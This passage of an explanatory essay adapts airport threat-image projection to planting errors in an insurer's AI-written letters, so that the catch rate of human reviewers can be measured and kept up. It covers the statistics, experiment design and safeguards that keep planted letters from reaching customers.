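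These students also saw far more planted targets than would be practical in any workplace. In the fourth experiment, planted targets appeared in a quarter of all displays, which doubled the share containing a target from 20 to 40 percent. The airport added fictional items to only about 3 percent of bags, so any benefit there should be smaller.

Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every item makes the low-prevalence effect worse, presumably because it mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Feedback on planted targets instead reminds people that targets exist. Becker and colleagues recommend it, although their planted targets also worked without feedback. Students who got feedback found more targets overall (75 percent against 68), but their advantage wasn't significantly larger in the part of the experiment with planted targets, so they may simply have been better searchers.

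### Evidence from airports

Direct evidence that TIP helps screeners find real weapons is thin. Becker and colleagues cite research by Catchpole and others in which detection improved at airports that had adopted TIP compared with those that hadn't, and screeners said it made the work more engaging. But airports that adopt TIP may differ in other ways, and US performance data are secret. At the European airport, the hit rate rose over four years to around 90 percent, but Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise came from screeners getting better at finding weapons and how much from their getting used to the images. In medicine, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

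TIP works better as a measure of screeners' performance. Buser and colleagues compared 1.2 million TIP results with about 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the screeners. Screeners found 79 percent of those items on average. A TIP hit rate one standard deviation higher was associated with about 46 percent higher odds of finding the item, which would raise the detection rate from 79 percent to about 85 percent.

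A single screener's score needs many fictional items before it means much. Psychologists express this as reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between people rather than chance. About 100 items gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. Decisions about individuals call for at least 0.8, and that took 214 items on average. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how reliability grows when a test becomes k times as long:

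new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Doubling the length of a test with a reliability of 0.7 raises its reliability to 1.4 / 1.7, or 0.82. An insurer that planted four errors a day in each reviewer's queue would need 25 working days to plant 100 errors per reviewer and nearly 11 weeks to plant 214, assuming its reviewers differ as much as the screeners did. The number needed also grows when nearly everyone scores well. By the last half-year at the airport, it took 189 items to reach a reliability of 0.7.

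### Planted errors in AI output

In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors of two to four points among an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, then had experts check the ratings. The experts objected to 44 percent of the planted errors and 10 percent of the correct ratings, a d′ of about 1.1. They caught 29 percent of two-point errors, 41 percent of three-point errors and 55 percent of four-point errors, so a catch rate is hard to interpret without knowing how large the errors were.

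About a quarter of the ratings the experts saw were planted errors, so reviewers might catch a smaller share in a working system where errors are rare. Anthropic's testers, who saw only one planted command in a whole session, caught a much smaller share, but the tasks differ too much for a fair comparison.

Two benchmarks from November 2026 tested AI reviewers by planting errors in scientific papers, and their designs are also useful for testing people. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that no system caught were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. People may also find omissions hard to notice, so the insurer should plant some, such as a letter that gives the cancellation limit but leaves out an exception for policies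 sold by phone. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) graded its errors from subtle to blatant, and almost every system caught more of the blatant ones. Grading planted errors this way would show the insurer how blatant an error must be before its reviewers notice it.

### Estimating how many errors reviewers miss

Planted errors also allow an estimate of the real errors that nobody has found. In an invented example, the insurer plants 50 errors among a month's letters and its reviewers catch 35, or 70 percent. They also catch 14 real errors. If real errors are as hard to find as planted ones, the reviewers caught 70 percent of those as well:

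real errors = real errors caught / share of planted errors caught = 14 / 0.70 = 20

About 20 real errors existed, and 6 went out to customers.

The estimate is rough. With 50 planted errors, the 95 percent interval for the catch rate is about 56 to 81 percent. That puts the number of real errors between 17 and 25, and the number missed between 3 and 11. Even these ranges are too narrow, because chance also affects how many real errors the reviewers caught.

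The assumption that planted and real errors are equally hard to catch matters more. If reviewers catch only 35 percent of real errors, half the rate for planted ones, then the letters contained 40 real errors and reviewers missed 26. The insurer can test the assumption by having someone thoroughly recheck a random sample of approved letters.

If the planted errors stay equally hard to catch, repeating the calculation each month also tracks how many errors the AI system makes. A rise from 20 estimated errors to 40 would reveal the kind of decline that most physicians in the heart-sound experiment failed to notice.

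The insurer should also add letters that someone has confirmed to be right, to measure how many good letters reviewers reject.

### Polished and plain errors

The insurer can put 25 of the same 50 errors in polished letters and 25 in plain ones to find out whether polish sways its reviewers. This applies the test for the two routes to daily work.

| | Polished letters | Plain letters | All |
|---|---|---|---|
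| Planted errors | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Caught | 14 | 21 | 35 |
| Catch rate | 56% | 84% | 70% |
| 95 percent interval | 37–73% | 65–94% | 56–81% |

Reviewers' detection rate was 28 percentage points lower for errors in polished letters, but the 95 percent interval runs from about 3 to 49 points, so polish might have almost no effect or a very large one. The difference is only borderline significant, with p = 0.03 on a standard chi-squared test and p = 0.06 on Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples better. The insurer would need around 330 planted errors in each style to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point difference.

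Reviewers might also catch fewer errors in the polished letters because those errors happened to be subtler. To rule this out, the insurer should write each error into both a polished and a plain letter, then show one version to half the reviewers and the other to the rest. Each reviewer should get some letters in each style, so that a careless reviewer lowers both catch rates. The letters known to be right should come in both styles too, because the remedy depends on whether polish makes reviewers accept more of all letters or only more of those with errors.

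### Objections and safeguards

Artificial errors may be easier to find than real ones. At the European airport, screeners found a larger share of fictional items than of the real items in covert tests. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) examined whether artificial-looking images were a possible reason, using 83 screeners and 600 images. About one image in six looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything around it or seemed to pass through a shoe. Odd angles made weapons only slightly easier to spot. The researchers estimate that the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8 percent without them, instead of 11.7 percent. An insurer can avoid the problem by copying real errors made by its AI system into real letters the system has written, and by comparing planted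 errors with those found in the thorough rechecks.

Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted errors. Screeners see the same images repeatedly, and Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace more of the easy images when the average hit rate approaches 90 percent. The insurer should retire each error after a reviewer has seen it. It should also vary the types of error it plants, because Becker and colleagues found no benefit for targets that were never planted.

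Feedback creates a subtler risk, because a screener who learns that a suspicious item wasn't a planted test may assume that the bag is safe. So when an insurance reviewer flags something that wasn't planted, the review system should never reply only "not a planted error". It should tell her that she may have found a real error and send the letter for correction.

Reviewers may resent being tricked by planted errors, particularly if their manager punishes them for a bad week. A reviewer who catches 70 percent of errors in the long run will catch five or fewer out of ten about 15 percent of the time, so the insurer should judge nobody on a handful of errors. It should announce the programme before it starts and use the results mainly to improve training and workload. Planted errors can also damage reviewers' trust in the AI system. If one letter in a hundred is really wrong and the insurer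 plants errors in three more, reviewers see about four times as many mistakes as the system makes. It should help to tell reviewers straight away which errors were planted and to publish the real error rate. If they still reject more letters known to be right than before, these measures haven't worked.

The worst outcome is that a planted error reaches a customer. The software should store the planted letter apart from the genuine one and give it no route to the outgoing mail, even if the reviewer approves it or the system crashes. After she decides, the software should delete the planted version and show her the genuine letter for an ordinary review, as screeners look again at the bag without the fictional weapon. Someone should confirm each day that every planted letter has been deleted. Access to the planting tool should also be limited. Stefani (1999), an official in the US transport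 department's audit office, reported that the Federal Aviation Administration had agreed to set controls over the use of its TIP software. When reviewers check an AI agent's actions, the insurer should plant only actions that have no effect if approved.
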